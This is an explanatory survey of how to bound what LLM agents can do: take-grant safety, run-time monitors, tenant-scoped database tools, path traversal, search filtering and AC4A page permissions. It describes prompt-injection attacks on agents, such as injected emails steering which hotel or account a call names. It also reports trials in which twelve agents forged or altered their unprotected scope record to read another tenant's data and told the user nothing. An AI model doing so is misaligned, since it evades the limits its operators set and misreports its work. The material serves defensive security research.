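Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command performs only one primitive operation, but they call such systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. They also point out that a particular protection system can be proved safe despite the general undecidability result. They compare this with the grammars of programming languages, where no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people prove that particular grammars are not.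 Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the result to mean that safety is never decidable, and they cite at least three systems for which it is.

Safety is decidable in the take-grant model, from the same year. Programs in this model can pass rights on in only two ways. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Programs can also create new objects and discard rights. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter from a computer-security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with showing that an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the size of the system.

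When every node in the model is an active program, two programs are linked if either has take or grant rights over the other. A program can obtain a right exactly when it already holds it or a chain of links connects it to a program that does. The direction of the rights doesn't matter, because two cooperating programs can create a new object and pass rights through it either way. If a planning agent can grant rights to a coding agent, and a payroll agent is linked to neither, the coding agent cannot obtain payroll rights, whatever the three agents do. A single grant link from the payroll agent to the planning agent would make it possible. The test covers only permissions, so the payroll agent could still read records and send the others copies.

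A designer can therefore choose rules that make the question easy to answer. In the two-tool agent, no call adds a right to the matrix, so the starting matrix already lists every right the agent can hold. L3M allows agents to create children, but refuses any request for a child whose grant exceeds its parent's. Eisenach and colleagues found that even a first-generation child's grant can still exceed the original grant at the top of the tree, because the child also receives access to its parent's own branches in the code repository, which the parent's stored grant does not list. The bound they proved therefore includes each ancestor's branches and mail permissions as well as the original grant. It stops applying when a human later issues a wider grant.

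Zhang and Zhang note that once an agent may run arbitrary commands in a shell, computing exactly what it could bring about would require solving the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. They instead compute a larger set that certainly contains everything the agent could do, and check that this set lies inside the allowance. For a shell in a sandbox, the set could be everything the sandbox permits, whatever the command. The check may reject some safe configurations, but it never approves an unsafe one.

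### What a run-time monitor can enforce

An enforcement point is a monitor that watches a run and can stop the next step. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which forbid some bad event. If a run violates a safety property, the bad event happens at a definite point, and nothing later can undo it. Eisenach and colleagues use Schneider's result in planning an extension to L3M.

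The configuration invariant is a safety property. If A ever leaves C, one particular call took it outside, and a monitor that covers every route can refuse that call. An enforcement point that refuses every call satisfies the invariant, but refusing calls cannot make the agent finish its task.

Secrecy is harder to express. Checking a policy that Alice should learn nothing about salaries requires comparing what she would see if the salaries were different, which cannot be done by looking at any single event. The invariant does not cover such policies, so the payroll agent could disclose salaries through two permitted calls. In *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, Eggert and van der Meyden (2018) prove that access control can enforce policies about who may learn what, even when these policies change while the system runs. Their definition of security compares different runs, so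 it requires more than keeping A inside C.

Eisenach and colleagues propose a way for a monitor to check part of secrecy. For each kind of sensitive data, the software would count the bytes an agent reads and the bytes it sends afterward. The amount leaked can't exceed the smaller total. If an agent reads 64 bytes of private data and then sends 100 bytes across two requests, it can have leaked at most 64 bytes. A limit on such a count is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a specific read or message. L3M does not yet implement the scheme, and the bound holds only if the software counts the bytes on every route in or out.

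### Permissions that an agent can earn

Some deployments give an agent more authority after it has performed well. Zhang and Zhang's second theorem bounds what such an agent can end up with. Begin with its initial authority. Add whatever the gate (the rule for releasing more) would release in response to evidence that the agent could produce with the authority already in the set, and cut the result back to the ceiling. Repeat until nothing new appears. Everything permitted by the final set is what Zhang and Zhang call Reach, and in every run

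effects ⊆ Reach ⊆ scope of the ceiling

Reach in this sense is an upper bound and may be larger than the R defined earlier. The construction does not track which pieces of evidence could occur in the same run, so it may include permissions that no run could use.

A coding agent might start with permission to read code and run tests. Ten passing test runs earn it permission to write code, and ten merged changes without a reported error earn it permission to deploy. If the agent can produce both kinds of evidence itself, Reach includes deployment from the start, because an attacker who controls the model can write tests that always pass and changes that do nothing. Zhang and Zhang prove that the analysis gives no bound below the ceiling in this case. If deployment instead requires a release manager's signature, which the agent cannot forge or obtain by any other action, Reach stops at writing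 code until the manager signs.

Test results can still be a sensible reason to give an agent more authority, because they help predict whether it will handle that authority well, but they do not limit what an attacker can do. Revoking unused permissions doesn't lower the bound either, because the agent can earn them again in the same way.

The theorem requires the same conditions as the basic proof, including complete mediation and a monitor that the agent cannot alter. Zhang and Zhang did not measure how often real deployments break these conditions or how many interruptions a gate would cause. No one can compute Reach exactly for an agent with a shell, so they recommend deploying the ceiling as the guarantee, because anyone can read it directly from the grant. However, they give no general method for choosing the ceiling.

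### Absent, refused or never observed

"The agent cannot read the payroll file" could be a claim about how someone built the deployment, about a check that runs each time, or about the results of tests. These give very different levels of assurance.

| Assurance | Payroll file | Basis | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible by construction | No tool or credential available to the agent can express the request | The way the deployment is built | A new tool, a new credential or a flaw in the trusted code |
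| Refused at run time | The model can ask, and an enforcement point rejects the call | A correct check on every call | A failure of any of the five conditions |
| Not observed | No test run read the file | The tests that somebody chose to run | A different model, prompt or attacker |

L3M relies on the strongest kind where it can. At start-up it creates a software token for each kind of authority in the agent's grant. Every operation that touches files, the network or the code repository takes such a token as an argument, and only the module that defines a token can create one. If the agent lacks the token a tool needs, the tool cannot make its call, so L3M leaves it off the model's list. Hiding tools would achieve little by itself, as with the read-only GitHub server that kept a broad token. Agent libOS keeps visibility and authority separate for this reason. An agent can add to the actions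 it may request without gaining authority over existing resources, and a trusted workflow can still run a hidden tool.

L3M checks individual requests at run time within each kind of authority it permits. An agent with no network token has no tool for fetching web pages, while an agent whose token names two hosts has the tool, but L3M refuses requests to any other host. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an injected instruction succeeds completely and ask what the model could then do, so their guarantees are about R rather than likely behaviour.

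Their proofs also leave gaps. The theorems cover individual checks, but the argument that the checks combine into a secure whole is informal, and they state that there is "no session-wide safety theorem". No theorem covers the tool in the build process that prevents other code from forging tokens. The proofs also depend on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and six small files of C code, among other components. They list these gaps, so a reader can tell which parts of the claim have been proved and which to examine.

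Removing authority lowered the agent's success rate. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks performed in a computer terminal, with three attempts at each. L3M's success rate over three attempts was 41.7% with a shell and no review of its calls. It was 27.0% without a shell and with every remaining tool either reversible or limited in advance by a token. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 59.5% with its permission checks turned off. Most of the gap between Claude Code and L3M without a shell probably comes from other differences in the software, since L3M did much worse than Claude Code even with a shell, and Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned it. The comparison is a rough first measurement because it covers only 37 tasks.

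In other runs, a second model reviewed each shell call, and the success rate barely changed. The review added about 2.6 model calls per shell call reviewed, and it judged around 90% of the calls "safe". Eisenach and colleagues do not count the reviewer as a security boundary, because it can be wrong. The induction requires an enforcement point that admits a call only if its declared pairs lie inside C, and a model that usually notices when they don't does not meet that requirement.

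Agent libOS combines run-time refusal with tests. Before an operation runs, it must pass checks on the agent's identity, its authority over the resource, the limits of the current task, policy or human approval, and the budget. Human approval cannot replace missing authority. In tests of the full system, Zhang reports 0 unauthorised effects out of 119 and 0 wrongful refusals out of 119. These results are evidence that the checks work in the situations tested, and with suitable sampling such counts can support a statistical bound, but they cannot show that every route passes through the checks. Zhang describes the results as specific to the configuration tested and names one deliberate exception, a read-only inspection of a local Git repository that runs before the ordinary authority check.

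## Database and record tools: who chooses the record

Many companies keep the records of all their customers in one database and label each row with the customer it belongs to. Each such customer is called a tenant. In software for managing hotels, each hotel can be a tenant, and a regional manager's account may cover several of them. Suppose the manager asks an agent for tonight's arrivals at one hotel. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, compare two tools that could fetch them:

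- get_reservations(hotel_id, limit) has an argument for the hotel. The model fills it in, and the server checks that the manager's account covers that hotel.
- get_reservations(limit) has no such argument. The server takes the hotel from a signed credential, which the agent cannot change without invalidating the signature.

When nothing goes wrong, both tools return the same rows.

### What a correct check leaves open

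Let E(p) be the set of tenants that principal p, the person for whom the agent acts, may read. Given an argument t, the server returns the rows of tenant t if t ∈ E(p) and refuses otherwise. Baig and colleagues point out that this common design relies on an assumption people rarely state. An ordinary program's code determines which tenant it requests, so an attacker has to change the code or steal the credential. A model chooses the argument based on its context, which may include a stranger's email. The check still blocks every hotel outside E(p), but the stranger may be able to steer the model to any hotel inside it. One successful injection can therefore reach

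Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p).

For illustration, if the manager's account covers 40 hotels with 5,000 reservations each, the agent can reach 200,000 reservations, but a task about one hotel needs at most 5,000. An agent working for a clerk at a single hotel can reach only that hotel's reservations. Most accounts in the system that Baig and colleagues studied covered few hotels, so the risk comes mainly from the small number of accounts that cover many.

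No component has failed here. If C is everything the manager's account covers, the server admits only calls inside C, and the other 39 hotels are unused allowance. If whoever wrote the configuration meant the agent to work on one hotel at a time, those 39 hotels are excess reach, and the server is enforcing the wrong set.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of popular software for building agents, namely LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model gets, but none checks the values of a call's arguments against a policy before running it unless the developer adds that check. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain executed a validly formatted call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because nothing checked whose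 account the call named.

Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. It also refused all 48 evasions in a prepared set, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reasons for each refusal and tried again. An earlier prototype had a bug that allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because that value never counts as above the limit. But even a bug-free list has the same weakness as the hotel check. If the operator approves 40 accounts, the model can choose any of them.

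### The confused deputy

The problem is a variant of one that Norm Hardy described in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The operating system let a compiler write to the system directory where it was installed, and users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells how a user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

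*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. In the compiler example, the operating system's check succeeded because it tested only whether the compiler could write to the file. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and that the check did not distinguish between them.

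*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and answers. The remedy is to check the request against the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

That remedy does not help the hotel manager, who has permission to read all 40 hotels. If a stranger's email steers the agent, the stranger is the one who lacks permission, and the server cannot detect the stranger's involvement. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes such cases: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The request can also pass through more than one agent. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and an email among them requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent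 without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential.

Baig and colleagues call a deputy "stochastic" when it meets three conditions. First, it holds authority over more resources than the request needs and selects which to use. Second, its selection isn't guaranteed to be correct and may differ on identical inputs. Third, it receives instructions and data through the same channel, so anyone who can place text where it reads can compete with the principal to direct it. A programmer could fix Hardy's compiler by making it check whose authority it was using, but a model can't reliably make that check because it may mistake an attacker's text for an instruction. Testing can't rule out a wrong selection either.

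Another remedy is capabilities, which Hardy mentions in the subtitle "why capabilities might have been invented". A user gives the compiler access to one particular file instead of a name to look up, much as the shell passes cat two open files in "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt". Removing the hotel argument from an agent's tool applies the same idea, because the model receives a tool already tied to one hotel.

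### Removing the argument

Some commercial software can already keep the model from choosing the record. Google's *AuthServices* describes "Authenticated Parameters" in the company's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. The Toolbox server fills in a parameter from the caller's identity token, and Google says this parameter is "not visible to the LLM". In one example, a tool selects the rows that match a user ID from the token. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows the same method with a tenant ID.

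The server must also refuse the argument if the model sends it anyway. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested 16 models on six tools with invented schemas. In five of the tools, the server supposedly accepted risky parameters that the schema left out, such as "delete" or "admin_bypass". The models sent one of these in 0.78% of 768 cases. That rate may not apply to real deployments, because half the trials used a prompt that told the model to try its best even if the tool had no documented way to do the task, and no live server executed the calls. Still, removing an argument from the schema only hides the choice when the server accepts the argument, since models can still send it. Baig and colleagues' MCP test server leaves the hotel argument out of the schema and also refuses calls that include it.

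### Testing the two designs on agents

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials on eight model configurations from five providers. The agents reached the tools through either a command line or MCP. The two transports enforced the rules identically in a comparison on 27 cases.

In each trial, an agent worked on a task for one hotel on behalf of a principal whose account covered three. In the first of three arms, the tool had a hotel argument and a correct entitlement check. In the second, the tool had no hotel argument and took the hotel from a record of the session. The third kept the argument but added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asked. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that a tool had returned a row from another hotel.

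In the most informative trials, the user asked for the same figures for another hotel on the plausible pretext of preparing a comparison between properties.

| Model | Leaks with a hotel argument | Leaks without it | Leaks with the argument and a standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not run |
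| Two small open-weight models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not run |
| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

When the tool took the hotel as an argument, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server answered all 26 requests. This 63% rate depends on the mix of models, since the three GPT-5.6 tiers never tried, but the server would have answered them too.

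Whether the 26 answers did any harm is debatable. The request came from the user, whose account covered the other hotel, and many companies would want the agent to comply. Baig and colleagues count the answers as leaks because the session was for one hotel. They chose an ordinary business request to show that neither the server nor a detector of malicious text can distinguish a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one.

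Without the argument, no call that named another hotel succeeded in any of the 56 trials. At least 24 agents visibly tried to get the data, and twelve got it by bypassing the tool's interface. The test software kept the session's scope in an unprotected plaintext record. Seven agents altered the record they had been given, and the other five created a new one. None mentioned this in its answer to the user.

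Baig and colleagues attribute the 12 leaks to the test set-up, because their production design carries the scope in a signed token. The deployed server refused all seven requests they sent with missing, altered or unsigned credentials, but they did not test whether it would accept a valid token. The leaks show that removing the argument achieves little if the agent can forge the scope that replaces it.

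The models did not leak in any of the 33 trials with the one-sentence standing instruction, and Baig and colleagues put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate at 10%. But the GPT-5.6 tiers had not leaked without the instruction either, so all the evidence that it works comes from Claude Opus 5, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and never with it. Nobody tested the instruction on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini, the models that most often followed the cruder attacks.

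The cruder attacks were a fake system directive in the user's message and an instruction hidden in a guest's record. With the hotel argument present, they caused leaks in 46 of 132 trials. Gemini leaked in 27 of 36 and GPT-5.4-mini in 18 of 36, while Claude and the GPT-5.6 tiers never leaked in 56 trials. In the other two arms, the same attacks caused no leaks in 108 trials. Baig and colleagues take this as evidence that the interface withstands such attacks. The evidence is weak because all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which didn't leak with the argument present either. The case for removing the argument depends on how the server works, which anybody can inspect, and very little on these trials.

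### Does having a shell make the difference?

All 12 agents that altered their scope had a shell. The small open-weight models had no shell and did not alter theirs. Baig and colleagues first attributed the difference to the shell, but those models also differed in size and maker. They therefore ran Claude Opus 5 over MCP with the same prompts, MCP tools and scope in two conditions, one with only those tools and one where it also had a shell and could read and write files. Without the hotel argument, it leaked in 0 of 15 trials in each condition (95% confidence interval 0% to 20%).

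So a shell does not by itself make an agent alter its scope. The comparison doesn't show that a shell is safe, since it tested only one model, and that model never altered its scope anywhere in the study. Some of these 30 trials must have used attacks that Claude resisted anyway, because the whole study contains only 13 pretext trials of Claude without the hotel argument. A model that doesn't use an opening now may do so in its next version. Whoever runs the agent can close the opening by making the server accept only a scope that the agent can neither change nor forge.

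The study also ran only four trials on each of the two open-weight models, too few to estimate any rate. All its database measurements come from one company's system, and three of the four researchers work for that company.

### Choosing one hotel for the session

Baig and colleagues state their formal security goal as follows. For any sequence σ of calls in p's session,

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p).

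The right-hand side is the same set as Reachable(p), the reach of the design that Baig and colleagues criticise. If the signed token lists all 40 of the manager's hotels, removing the hotel argument leaves the agent's reach unchanged. It may even make things worse, since one call for reservations could return rows from all 40. Their design also lets a tool offer the model a choice among the principal's tenants, provided the server checks the selection, so the model can again choose the hotel. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal limits reads to the credential's entitlement, not necessarily to the tenant intended for the session.

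The improvement in the experiment came from tying each session to one hotel. In practice, an agent gets the same benefit only if something outside the model, such as the page from which the manager opens the agent, chooses the hotel, and the credential covers only that hotel. The agent's reach is then Rows(t₀) for the chosen hotel t₀, whatever the model writes. When records belong to individual users, no choice is needed because the user's identity already determines the rows, as when an airline passenger asks where their bag is.

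This makes some legitimate work harder. A manager who wants to compare two hotels needs a second session or a separate tool whose fixed scope covers both, perhaps one that returns only totals. A configuration's author who expects many such comparisons may reasonably accept the larger reach. The other hotels then belong in C, and the author should describe the guarantee as covering the whole account.

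Another defense keeps the argument but checks where its value came from. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. An injected message proposes the same payment to a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so only the origin of the recipient reveals the attack. In ToolFence, an isolated model reads the user's request and the tools' schemas, but no outside content, and writes rules about which sources may supply each argument. Conventional software then checks every call against the rules. With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 2.0 percentage points, and a measured subset of runs took 1.63 times as long.

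This suits tasks where the resource needed becomes clear only during the work, so a session credential can't be limited to it in advance. But the rules come from a model, and when they don't cover a step, a second, isolated model can extend them. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from any model's output, directly or indirectly, because an attack that corrupts the call could corrupt the policy too. Showing a model only the user's request makes such corruption harder, though the model may still misinterpret the request. A check on where a value came from would probably also have allowed the 26 comparison requests, because the user supplied the other hotel's name.

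### Where the filter sits

Baig and colleagues build their system around five properties, which they call invariants.

| Invariant | Requirement | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Interface invariance | No tool argument selects a tenant | Injected text makes the model name another hotel |
| Context binding | The scope comes only from a token whose signature the server has verified | A client claims another identity in a request header |
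| Enforcement relocation | A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter to every query | A developer forgets the filter in a new tool |
| Transitive scope closure | The filter covers every table that a query joins | A query about one hotel's bookings returns another hotel's guest records |
| Egress minimisation | One function masks personal details in every result | A new tool returns guests' phone numbers |

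The paper argues that the system keeps reads inside E(p) under certain assumptions. These resemble the general conditions for a guarantee, and include that all data passes through the enforcement path and that the identity provider lists the right tenants. The paper describes this as a conditional argument, not a machine-checked proof, and supports it with tests and a code analysis that found every tool with database access used the filtered route.

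Joins were a serious gap. Suppose a guest who first stayed at hotel A later books hotel B, and the booking points to the customer record that A created. A query that filters only the bookings table by hotel will return A's record to someone allowed to read only B's records. In the worst relationship between two tables, 15.72% of rows linked records from different hotels this way. An agent using such a query would exceed its scope even if the model behaved perfectly.

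The filter can sit in the database or in the application. If each tool adds its own filter, a system with 30 tools and 20 tables has up to 600 places where a developer could forget it, and each omission silently exposes other tenants' data. Both enforcement points that Baig and colleagues describe solve this problem, but they differ in what happens when code bypasses the intended route.

An administrator can enforce the filter in the database by giving the application's account access only to views, which are stored queries that can include a filter, and not to the underlying tables. Google Cloud's *parameterized secure views overview* recommends this approach in its AlloyDB database for queries that a model writes from a user's question. The application supplies the user's ID, the view returns only that user's rows, and a direct query of the table fails with a "permission denied" error.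 Some other databases have row-level security, which applies a filter to the tables themselves.

An application choke point is a single module that handles every query and always adds the filter. It rejects raw database commands, so a developer who tries to skip the filter gets an error. However, the application's database account can still read every tenant's rows, so any code that opens its own connection can read them too. Baig and colleagues' production system uses a choke point because changing the production database required an approval they did not have. They tested the database-enforced version only on a local copy.

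Enforcing the filter in the database still leaves some ways around it. In MySQL, the application account can change the variable that holds the session's scope. SQL Server can make the equivalent value read-only, but this setting is optional, and an example in Microsoft's documentation omits it. Microsoft also warns that people who can write their own queries may be able to use side channels to infer that hidden rows exist. The same warning applies to an agent whose tool accepts any query the model writes. A tool with a few fixed queries gives the agent fewer ways to find out about hidden rows.

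### The cost of a scope with many tenants

A filter for one hotel is a simple comparison, and the database can use an index to go straight to the matching rows. A manager's scope is a set of hotels, which must come from the session so that individual tools cannot alter it. The obvious ways to test whether a row's hotel is in that set pass the hotel column through a function, which makes the database scan every index entry instead of going straight to the matching ones. Baig and colleagues avoided this by turning the set into a small temporary table and joining it to the data. They measured several versions for a scope of three hotels.

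| How the query applies the scope | Median time (ms) | Suitable for a database view |
|---|---|---|
| Membership function, JSON_CONTAINS | 5,781 | Yes |
| Membership function, FIND_IN_SET | 1,330 | Yes |
| Join to a temporary table | 101 | Yes |
| List of hotels written into each query | 81 | No |
| The production choke point, with two extra checks | 453 | No |

The join was 57 times faster than the slowest function and nearly as fast as a list written by hand. The join helps only where the hotel column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables the tools could read had no such index.

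The choke point writes the list into each query, but its queries took much longer than queries with the list alone. Most of the extra time came from a filter that excludes deleted records and had no suitable index. The missing index probably also explains a sudden slowdown for larger scopes. With 10 hotels, a query through the choke point took about 1.1 seconds. With 15, the database switched to a different query plan and the query took 10 seconds. The database-enforced version took 1.5 seconds even with 20 hotels, so the safer option was also faster in this system. Baig and colleagues could not add the index to test their explanation because they had only a read-only copy of the database.

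They also open a new connection for every request, because a reused connection could carry one manager's scope into another's session. This added 638 milliseconds per request, though part of that came from their own network. They now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the scope each time. They had avoided this because a faulty reset would silently expose another tenant's data.

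Tying a session to one hotel removes the set of hotels, but it does not automatically make queries fast. With one hotel in scope, the database-enforced version took 186 milliseconds. The production choke point took 1,378 milliseconds, longer than with 10 hotels, because the database used yet another query plan.

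## File, search and browser tools: names, copies and pages

A server usually can't choose the file before a session starts, as it can with the hotel, because an agent tracking down a fault learns which file matters by reading others. A model also writes a search query without knowing which documents will match, and opens a web page without knowing everything on it. With these tools the model has to choose the file, query or page itself, so a guarantee depends on checking that choice.

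### From a path to a file

A file tool usually takes a path, such as reports/q3.txt, and compares it with a list of permitted folders. But the operating system works out where the path leads again each time a program opens the file, using the procedure described in the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*. A path that begins with a slash starts at the root of the file system, and any other path starts at the program's current folder. The system looks up each part in turn and, if the part is a folder, moves into it. If the part is a symbolic link, which holds another path, the system resolves that path first and continues from wherever it leads. Two dots mean the parent folder. One path can pass through up to 40 links.

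Suppose an agent may read only files in /data/reports. Software that tests whether a path begins with those characters will also admit /data/reports-old/pay.csv. Comparing whole folder names fixes this, but a symbolic link can still lead outside the folder. If the agent requests /data/reports/archive/../q3.txt, software that simplifies the path as text removes "archive/.." and approves /data/reports/q3.txt. But if "archive" is a link to /backup/2025, Linux follows the link in the original path, moves up to /backup, and opens /backup/q3.txt.

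A canonical path is the path left after the system resolves every link and every pair of dots. Checking it catches both errors as long as nothing changes before the program opens the file. But Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, explains to Go programmers that an attacker who can write to part of the file system may replace a folder with a link after the check, and the program then follows the link.

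Handles close this gap. When a program opens a file or folder, the operating system gives it a handle, which keeps referring to the same object whatever happens to its path, as Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains. The Linux manual's *openat2(2)* describes a call that takes a folder's handle, a path and a setting named RESOLVE_BENEATH. The kernel checks the path and opens the file in one operation, which fails if any step of the path leaves the folder. It also fails if someone moves folders during the look-up and the kernel cannot rule out an escape.

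| What the software checks | A folder with a similar name | A link out of the folder | A link created after the check | A bind mount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First characters of the path | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Folder names, after tidying the text | Refused | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Canonical path | Refused | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| Each step from a folder handle | Refused | Refused | Refused | Admitted |

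A bind mount makes one folder's contents appear inside another. Creating one requires administrator rights, and Neil excludes bind mounts from the threats that os.Root, Go's handle-based interface, defends against. A separate Linux setting blocks them, but it also breaks legitimate uses. Handles also depend on correct code. os.Root mishandled a slash at the end of a path and could follow a link out of the folder, a flaw that Go's developers fixed in 2026.

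### A repaired flaw in an MCP file server

The Model Context Protocol project publishes a reference server that gives agents access to chosen folders. In versions before 0.6.4, symbolic links inside a permitted folder could give access to unintended files, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) describes the similar-name error, which version 0.6.3 fixed.

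In the old version, even a perfect configuration left a gap between C and R. C contained the files in one folder, but R also contained whatever the links in that folder led to, provided the server's own account could read it. The flaw required a suitable link to be there already or somebody to put one there, which is plausible because downloaded archives can contain links.

The same class of flaw has appeared in other servers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a server that checked the path before resolving links and then read the file with a function that follows them. In September 2026 Eve, an automated security researcher, reported a subtler case on a public mailing list. The server refused to read a file through a link, but its search tool returned text from that file because it checked only the folder where the search started, not each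 item it found there. Testing only the reading tool would have missed this flaw. Eve says the reference server does check every item. The maintainer had not replied when Eve posted the report, so the finding rests on Eve's own tests.

### Filtering search results before or after retrieval

A call to search a company's documents does not name any document for an enforcement point to check. So the search service has to apply the user's permissions, either before or after it ranks the documents.

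Suppose an index covers 10,000 documents, the user may read 500 of them, and the agent asks for the ten best matches. If the service picks the top ten from the whole index and then removes those the user may not read, an average of 0.5 documents remain, assuming that permission is unrelated to relevance. About 60% of searches return nothing. To return ten results, the service would have to retrieve about 200 documents. People mostly search for things close to their own work, so real results should be better, but forbidden documents still take up places, as they did in Liu's memory experiment.

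Filtering first avoids the waste, but it relies on a copy of the permissions stored in the index. If an administrator withdraws access to a folder at nine in the morning and the index updates at midnight, the search goes on returning text from that folder for 15 hours. A filter applied afterwards can ask the original system about each of the ten results, which is cheap enough to do for every search. Doing both gives

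results ⊆ {d : the user could read d at the last update} ∩ {d : the user may read d now}.

An out-of-date index can then hide a document that the user has just gained access to, but it can't expose one that the user has lost access to. However, if someone deletes a salary from a document that everyone may read, the index may still contain the old passage. The search can then return that passage, which will pass both filters.

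Many companies use one index for all their staff. If the tool filters before searching, one query without the filter exposes everybody's records, as in the hotel database. If it filters afterwards, each search processes everybody's documents, and a fault in the last step passes forbidden text to the model. Either way, a ranking formula that depends on how rare a word is across the whole index can reveal a little about documents the user cannot see. A separate index for each group avoids this, but shared documents must be stored several times.

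### An assistant that returned labelled email

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a user's files and email. A company can attach a sensitivity label such as "confidential" to an item and write a data loss prevention rule to stop Copilot from processing items with that label. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a code error, identified on 21 January 2026, let Copilot summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The inbox seems to have been unaffected. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

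The DLP rule allowed Copilot to read less than its user could, and Copilot exceeded that limit. In the terms used here, C was everything the user could read minus the labelled items, so the labelled items in those two folders were excess reach. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the users had written the affected emails themselves, but it does not address the limit on Copilot. Microsoft also conceded that Copilot had not behaved as designed.

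Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test run after the error was fixed. The tester asked about an invented "Project Bunny", which was mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label. That reply confirmed that the project existed, which may itself be secret if the project is a planned takeover. If the search had excluded labelled items before matching, it would not have found the email.

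### Site addresses and logged-in browsers

When a person logs in to a website, the browser stores a token and sends it with every later request, and the site treats those requests as the person's own. An agent that controls the browser therefore has all the rights of the account. A rule that lets it visit a calendar site permits it to read, change and create events on any day. Over one year, that is 365 × 3 = 1,095 combinations of day and action, and a task that only needs to read June's events requires 30 of them.

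A rule based on web addresses can't separate reading from writing, because the page that displays calendar events also has the button for creating them. Prompt injections can also arrive through an address that the user was right to approve, since a webmail site shows whatever strangers have sent.

### AC4A: permissions on parts of a site

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes a finer unit of permission that works for both programming interfaces and web pages. Each application describes its resources as a tree. In a calendar's tree, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines part of a tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. Permission for one node covers everything below it.

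For a programming interface, the application's developer writes a permission function that takes the name and actual arguments of a call and returns the permissions the call needs. A request for events from 1 January to 15 February 2026 needs permission for 46 days. The function may round this up to two whole months, or 59 days. Rounding up is safe, but the user then has to grant 13 days that the task doesn't require.

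AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs, and admits the call only if nothing remains. If a call needs June and July and the user has granted June, then

Remaining = {June, July} \ {June} = {July},

so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that July is missing. Applications supply the subtraction function as well. Sharma and Grossman state that the check is sound if this function never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned the empty set would satisfy it and approve every call. What the check requires is Need \ Have ⊆ Remaining, so that the function never drops a resource the user has not granted.

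The permission function corresponds to declared(c) in the two-tool proof, and AC4A cannot verify it. If the function reports only January for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A allows the call even though it exceeds the user's grant.

AC4A uses a configuration file to link elements of a web page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every element the agent lacks permission for, and it repeats the check whenever the page or the permissions change. The box hides the element only on the screen, so an agent that could read the page's underlying code might still find the text, and a keyboard shortcut might still trigger a hidden button's action.

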